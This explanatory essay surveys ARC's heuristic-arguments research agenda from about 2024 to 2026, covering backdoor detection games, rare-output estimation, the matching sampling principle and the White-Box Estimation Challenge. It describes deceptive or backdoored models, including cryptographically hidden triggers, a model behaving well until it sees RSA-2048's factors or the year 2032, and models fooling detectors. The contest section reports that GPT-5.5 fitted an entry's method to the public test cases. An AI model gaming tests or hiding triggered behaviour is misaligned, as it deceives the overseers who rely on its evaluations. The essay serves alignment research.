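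The pattern of NOT gates involves 15 pairs of connections, one from each half, and adds 15 bits to the explanation. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to give different outputs, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. This reduces the remaining surprise by barely more than the 15 bits added. Describing the seven pairs of AND and OR gates adds seven more bits and shows that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half. Since "X or not X" is always true, no surprise remains. Hilton had built the circuit by negating a random top half, so there was no further structure to find.

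An explanation like this can show more than the tests that prompted it. Someone who knew only that the circuit gives TRUE at least 99% of the time would probably find the same 23 bits, and could then deduce that it always gives TRUE. For a network, Hilton imagined starting with a generic explanation and tuning its adjustable parameters to reduce total surprise. Researchers would probably have to tune it while the network was training, to account for anything that training had hidden in the network.

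The bit count depends on what one initially treats as random. The OR gate counts as one bit only because Hilton assumed that AND and OR were equally likely, and it is much less clear what to assume about a trained network.

### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studied backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive alignment. Cryptographers had already shown that it can be infeasible to tell a backdoored model from a clean one by inspecting the model alone. The ARC researchers therefore also gave the defender a particular input and asked whether the defender could recognize it as the trigger. Their game has four steps.

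1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess, because the attacker could swap the roles of f and f\*.

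With unlimited computing power, the defender wins with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters.

The winning strategy is to train a fresh model on a small sample of the given function's answers and record its answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Small samples usually miss the few inputs that the backdoor affects, so the fresh models tend to learn the ordinary function. If the majority answer differs from the given function's answer, the defender flags the input. The constants in the proof give the defender a failure probability of at most about 15dε. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input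 in a million, that is 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in ten thousand, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

Real defenders have limited time, so they need an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues proved that one exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, removes from the key whatever determines the answer on the trigger, hard-codes the opposite answer, and scrambles the circuit to hide the edit. Without the original key, the defender can only guess the right answer on the trigger, and so cannot tell that the circuit is giving the wrong one.

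Backdoors are easier to defend against in decision trees. A decision tree checks one input variable at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each leaf k steps down receives a fraction 2^−k of them. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf, and random inputs seldom reach one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs gets past 30 steps. The defender only has to check how deep the given input goes. The researchers called this a "mechanistic" defence because it uses how the tree computes its answer and never runs the tree on any other input.

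This defence is hard to extend to richer functions. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a defender could not catch the trigger by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, but a defender would have to know which form to try.

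In an ARC post with the same title as the talk, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, Hilton and Xu considered how far these results apply to deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model often behaved differently from an honest one during training, training would remove the deception. So ε should be small, which seems to favour the defender. But a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, so it isn't random. Fresh models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. Hilton and Xu concluded that the voting strategy probably works only because of this flaw in the analogy.

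The impossibility result doesn't apply directly to real networks either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, although trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. Developers can also watch the whole training process, which may help them much as the secret key would help the defender in the game. The decision-tree defence is the best support for ARC's approach, but decision trees are far simpler than the models ARC was worried about.

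### Estimating rare outputs

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC described how this might expose a deceptive model. Researchers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could encounter after release. They would then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs from that distribution.

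Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a much simpler version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, with every token drawn independently. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

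To find the true probabilities, they ran the models about 4.3 billion times (2³²), which was practical only because the models were small. Even then, a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times, so the lowest measured probabilities are uncertain by roughly half. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs (2¹⁶), which gives plain sampling about one chance in 15,000 of seeing a one-in-a-billion token.

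Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input a million times more likely, a hit on that input gets a millionth of the weight. One method raised the probability of input tokens that tended to increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high score, so it could also capture effects that depend on combinations of tokens.

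The other two methods recorded the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to rarer ones, so they did not need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The method closest to ARC's ideas, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Combining the first part from any sample with the second part from any other turned n samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,000 samples would give more than 4 billion.

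Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number every time. Treating positions separately worked best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, though results varied a lot between distributions.

The method inspired by heuristic arguments beat plain sampling but did worse than searching for inputs. A reply in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a discussion under a post by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, called this a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one. That assessment seems fair. ARC had also left out more advanced sampling methods, which might have widened the gap.

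ARC's answer was that searching must fail in some cases. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2^−256. The experiments did not include anything like this. They also covered only single tokens, which a developer could block with a filter, while the dangerous behaviour that worried ARC would probably involve long outputs and plans.

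Later work partly supports ARC's answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searching often finds no input that triggers the rarest targets, so the estimate falls to zero. The problem therefore also arises in language models, without any cryptography. But the paper also found a weakness in the presumption of independence. Activations can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, especially when a few extreme values dominate, and this mostly leads to overestimates for rare events. The paper's alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities, so six steps with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) described the field as being in its infancy and cited Wu and Hilton among the few earlier studies.

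### How the parts fit together

Hilton's October 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, explains how these projects were related and what the early papers were for. Much of what ARC now considers central came later, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

ARC aimed to design AI systems that try to do what their operators want, using methods that would still work on much more capable models. Hilton divided most of the work into two problems. One was to keep a model aligned on unfamiliar inputs, where deceptive alignment is the standard example of failure. The other was to get a model to report what it believes rather than what a person would think.

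ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem of honest reporting with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. It may predict that they will show the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

Hilton hoped that heuristic arguments would help with both problems. For unfamiliar inputs, developers could use low probability estimation to select models for which there is no argument for how they could behave catastrophically, even hypothetically. For the vault, they could check whether the prediction had arisen in an unusual way. The backdoor game was a simplified version of that check, with mechanistic defences in place of heuristic arguments.

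Surprise accounting was still informal, and researchers still needed a way to search for explanations without biasing the resulting estimates. Because ARC planned for the worst case, it also needed every possible behaviour to have an explanation, so a single counterexample could be a problem. Some facts may have no deeper explanation than an observed average. Hilton gave the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn, which follows from the rules of chess but which people know from experience.

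A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy thought that heuristic arguments were useful but that no results justified making everything else depend on them. The commenter compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from ideas about cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple rules). The commenter also wanted more practical tests. For example, ARC had not proposed which parts of an image network to treat as independent in order to capture the random texture of a cat's fur.

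The reply from ARC's side called this probably the best critique the agenda had received. The reply admitted that it did not fully answer the central concern and that ARC had focused too much on an overly specific version of the idea. It defended a mathematical approach by saying that existing interpretability research had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. The commenter thought this standard too strict, because it would have denied Darwin credit until breeders used the theory of evolution. The standard was also awkward for ARC, whose own method had just done worse than a simpler one in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

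## ARC's narrower goal: beating random sampling, 2025 to 2026

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for 15 months and left in January 2025, no longer believing in its plans. Matolcsi wrote in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that either ARC's direction was fundamentally unsound or Matolcsi still misunderstood the basics after more than a year of trying. ARC had supported the writing of Matolcsi's three critical posts and recommended them to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. During 2025, ARC moved to a more specific goal, which answers some of the criticism.

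### Matolcsi's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, but nothing in its weights explains why he did. ARC therefore has to accept some facts as given. But if it also accepted "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as given, it would learn nothing about deception. Matolcsi knew of no rule for deciding which facts ARC could accept without explanation.

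Matolcsi also doubted that an automated search for explanations would focus on what matters. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never uncover the model's plan to deceive.

In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi raised another objection, based on an old example of Christiano's. A deceptive model could decide to behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that present computers cannot factor. Researchers cannot put the factors into their test inputs because they do not know them. Any input distribution they write down gives the right factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the chance that the model misbehaves would be too small to affect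 training. ARC accepted the objection and expected to need a more sophisticated method.

In a 2025 reply, ARC conceded much of the point about unexplained facts. It said that any model dangerous enough to worry about will have learned from real-world data, so ARC could not avoid the problem in a realistic application. But it still thought it would be easier to start by working out what an explanation is.

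### The matching sampling principle

ARC described its new goal in *Competing with sampling* in November 2025. Suppose developers have a detector that marks a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. They could search for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, and train the model to make such outputs less likely. To do this, they need to know how often the detector would mark an output as catastrophic, which is low probability estimation again. A clever model might also fool the detector, but ARC treats that as a separate problem. Rare failures matter because they can become common when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

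Knowing how a computation works can greatly reduce the computation needed for such an estimate. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million runs in total.

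The estimate is right only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Matolcsi had raised a similar case, in which a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Unkind prompts may often be untrue as well, but that correlation is in what people write, so studying the model's weights may not reveal it.

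The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that, for any architecture, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as random sampling, on average over random instances. A mechanistic estimate is derived from a model's weights rather than from observed inputs and outputs. With random sampling, averaging the outputs of 1/ε² runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

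ARC conjectures that each architecture has an estimator G that takes a network's weights and a short explanation π of their structure, and meets three conditions for every ε:

1. G takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. Its error is no worse than sampling's: E_c[(G − μ_c)²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_c].
3. It is mechanistic.

Here c is a randomly chosen question about the network, μ_c is the true average output for that question, and Var_c is the variance of the output. ARC added c because, with a single fixed question, π could contain just the answer. Since π can only be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, it generally can't hold the answers to every possible question.

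ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is that the estimator must never assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. For example, suppose a crude argument predicts that a network with 20-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the estimator checks 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation must estimate 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has checked only 100 of roughly a million inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short reason to exist, which π should supply.

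Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center explained in June 2026 that the rule also applies inside the network. An estimator may not infer from 100 runs that two neurons are generally correlated. It may choose at random which cases to check, as long as it does not extrapolate from them. The method forbids extrapolation because a deceptive model can behave well in tests, and sampling would extrapolate from that good behaviour.

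ARC conjectures only that it can match sampling, because sometimes there is no structure to exploit. If a circuit's average depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check 512, a mechanistic estimator does only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling in every case will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. ARC's safety case depends on this, but the MSP does not guarantee it.

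The basic MSP is also only a claim that a good explanation exists, which is little use if nobody can find it. In a stronger version, a second program builds π while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. According to Winer, one reason to watch the training is that nobody could explain a network's weights afterwards if they were scrambled as thoroughly as the circuits in the backdoor game.

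### What the new goal answers

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi again, with bolder answers. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, including the value of a chess queen, which Hilton had suggested in 2024 might have no deeper explanation. ARC should be able to predict how much losing the queen hurts a given model's chances against a given opponent more accurately than by playing out games.

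This largely answers the worry about where the search effort goes. ARC now wants one explanation about as large as the network, rather than a separate one for each behaviour. This explanation grows during training and helps with any typical question. The estimator handles unimportant details by computing for longer, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts to explain. The answer depends on the conjecture behind it, which could be shown to be clearly wrong.

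Real-world data remains a problem, because reasoning about a network cannot reveal how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC would learn such facts from samples, preferring simple ones, and then take them as given when explaining the network's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should avoid it. That is a reasonable reply to Matolcsi, but ARC has not tested it and still has to choose which facts about the data to learn. The RSA-2048 objection remains unanswered, because an accurate estimate of an astronomically small probability is still astronomically small.

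### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that had learned simple tasks. ARC had studied one task, finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, for much longer than the others.

The smallest example in ARC's post has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons, A and B, which replace any negative result with zero. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Given 3 and then 5, the hand-built version works as follows.

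1. A receives 3 and keeps it. B receives −3 and becomes 0.
2. When the 5 arrives, A becomes B − A + 5 = 2. B would become A − B − 5 = −2, so it becomes 0.
3. The first position scores A − B = 2 and the second scores B − A = −2. The network picks the first position, which held the 3.

For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

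Training produced a similar network with less exact weights. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. In four regions, the larger coefficient favors the correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when the two numbers are almost the same, which happens on about one input in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured error rate, and ARC got it from a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

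The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 parameters, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. They roughly matched sampling and think they more or less fully understand the network.

The researchers only partly understand the next network they studied closely, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for instance, roughly tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections that the researchers could not untangle. They used the same ideas to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but could not turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained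 network's accuracy. ARC, whose plan has to work on models with trillions of parameters, challenged others to match sampling on this network and said it would count success as a major breakthrough.

### Random networks

ARC made more progress with untrained networks. In May 2026 Wilson Wu, Hilton, Christiano and three others published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then, in the main experiments, replaces negative results with zero. The task is to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs are normally distributed.

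The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. If the neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and each input has mean 0 and variance 1, the sum also has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), about 0.4. Random sampling would take about 3,400 runs to estimate that average to within about 0.01.

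The next layer is harder, because its inputs are no longer normally distributed and several of them depend on the same original inputs. The researchers track this with cumulants, statistics that include the mean, variance and covariance, and relations among three or more neurons. They start with the known cumulants of the inputs and work out how each layer changes them, treating each layer's values as nearly normal and correcting for the largest departures. Their estimate is the mean they calculate for the last layer, which they get without running the network.

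For an MLP with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best method takes at most n/ε² up to a constant, a factor of n less. This holds when n is large and ε, the required error, is small enough. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best methods beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, according to ARC's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. But they often took longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers had not optimized the code for real hardware.

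The results for rare outputs matter more for ARC's purpose. Using as much computation as N random samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%, even though N samples would usually include no output that rare. This is a clear improvement on 2024, when the method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than searching for inputs, although these networks are much simpler than the transformers tested then.

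The researchers also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This did not beat ordinary training, but it showed that a network can be trained on a mechanistic estimate. Developers might use this method to train a model to avoid a disaster that had never appeared in any sample.

The method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, the higher-order relations it ignores can become important. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. ARC now needs a way to update the explanation after each step of training. It has ideas for this but no working method, and it expects this to be much harder.

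### The public contest

ARC's method also gets worse as networks get deeper. In late May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to find better methods. Contestants could use any method to estimate the average activations of random MLPs, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling.

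The Phase 1 results did not support this. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, shows why cumulant methods did poorly. Errors in the estimated means barely shrink from one layer to the next, so they accumulate. The gain from ARC's third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. But the top entrants published nothing, so their methods may have been different.

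AIcrowd explained in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the organizers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. This suits a contest meant to improve such methods, but it also makes a good Phase 2 result for them weaker evidence that they are better than sampling. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported that a one-person team using a cumulant method was in about tenth place in September. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a participant said the winners would be named on 15 November. The prizes depend on how AIcrowd ranks the entries on networks that contestants have not seen, not on the public leaderboard.

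ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to find out how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score. One contestant reported that models did almost all the research, idea generation and experiments for an entry. When the score suddenly improved, the contestant asked a second model to check, and it found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the method to the public test cases. Most contestants did not publish accounts like this, so the available accounts don't show how much of the work models did overall.

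### Christiano's return and the odds

Christiano left ARC for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Hilton became ARC's executive director. In mid-2026 Christiano returned to that post and Hilton became vice president of research. Christiano also joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, so Hilton, who had publicly questioned the company's honesty in March, now works under one of its directors.

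When Christiano returned, he estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he called ARC the most promising single backup. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Matolcsi had reported that people at ARC usually put the chance at 10 to 20%.

Christiano thought it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. The riskier assumption was that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thought less likely than not. He expected ARC's work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

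The main objection in the comments came from a reader who thought 20 to 30% was far too low. Christiano had written that today's models are not aligned with what people intend, so the commenter could not see how existing methods could have a 70 to 80% chance of continuing to work until AI is superhuman. The commenter added that most so-called alignment work is ordinary reinforcement learning, and that no technique in use had a chance of scaling much further.

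Christiano replied that "break down" meant developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Models can be misaligned in smaller ways long before that. He also counted adjustments to reinforcement learning among the existing methods and was more hopeful about them than the commenter was.

The definition resolves the apparent contradiction but not the disagreement about how far current methods will go. If the commenter is right, a backup like ARC is worth more than Christiano estimated. Christiano made a better argument against joining ARC in his reply, which was that existing methods may be good enough in principle, but AI may still take over because developers apply them badly. In that case, people might do more good by helping developers apply those methods well.

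### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC quickly got a negative answer to one conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported the result on 4 December 2026 in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/m after m samples, so the sum of these errors over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup.

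The researchers achieved this for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the MSP, which only requires an estimator to match sampling. It does count against a stronger belief that Christiano had attributed to ARC a few months earlier, that mechanistic estimates improve faster on every problem than the best method based on observation. It matters less for the safety plan, which needs a large advantage only on trained networks. None of the successes that Hilton and colleagues listed involves a trained network.
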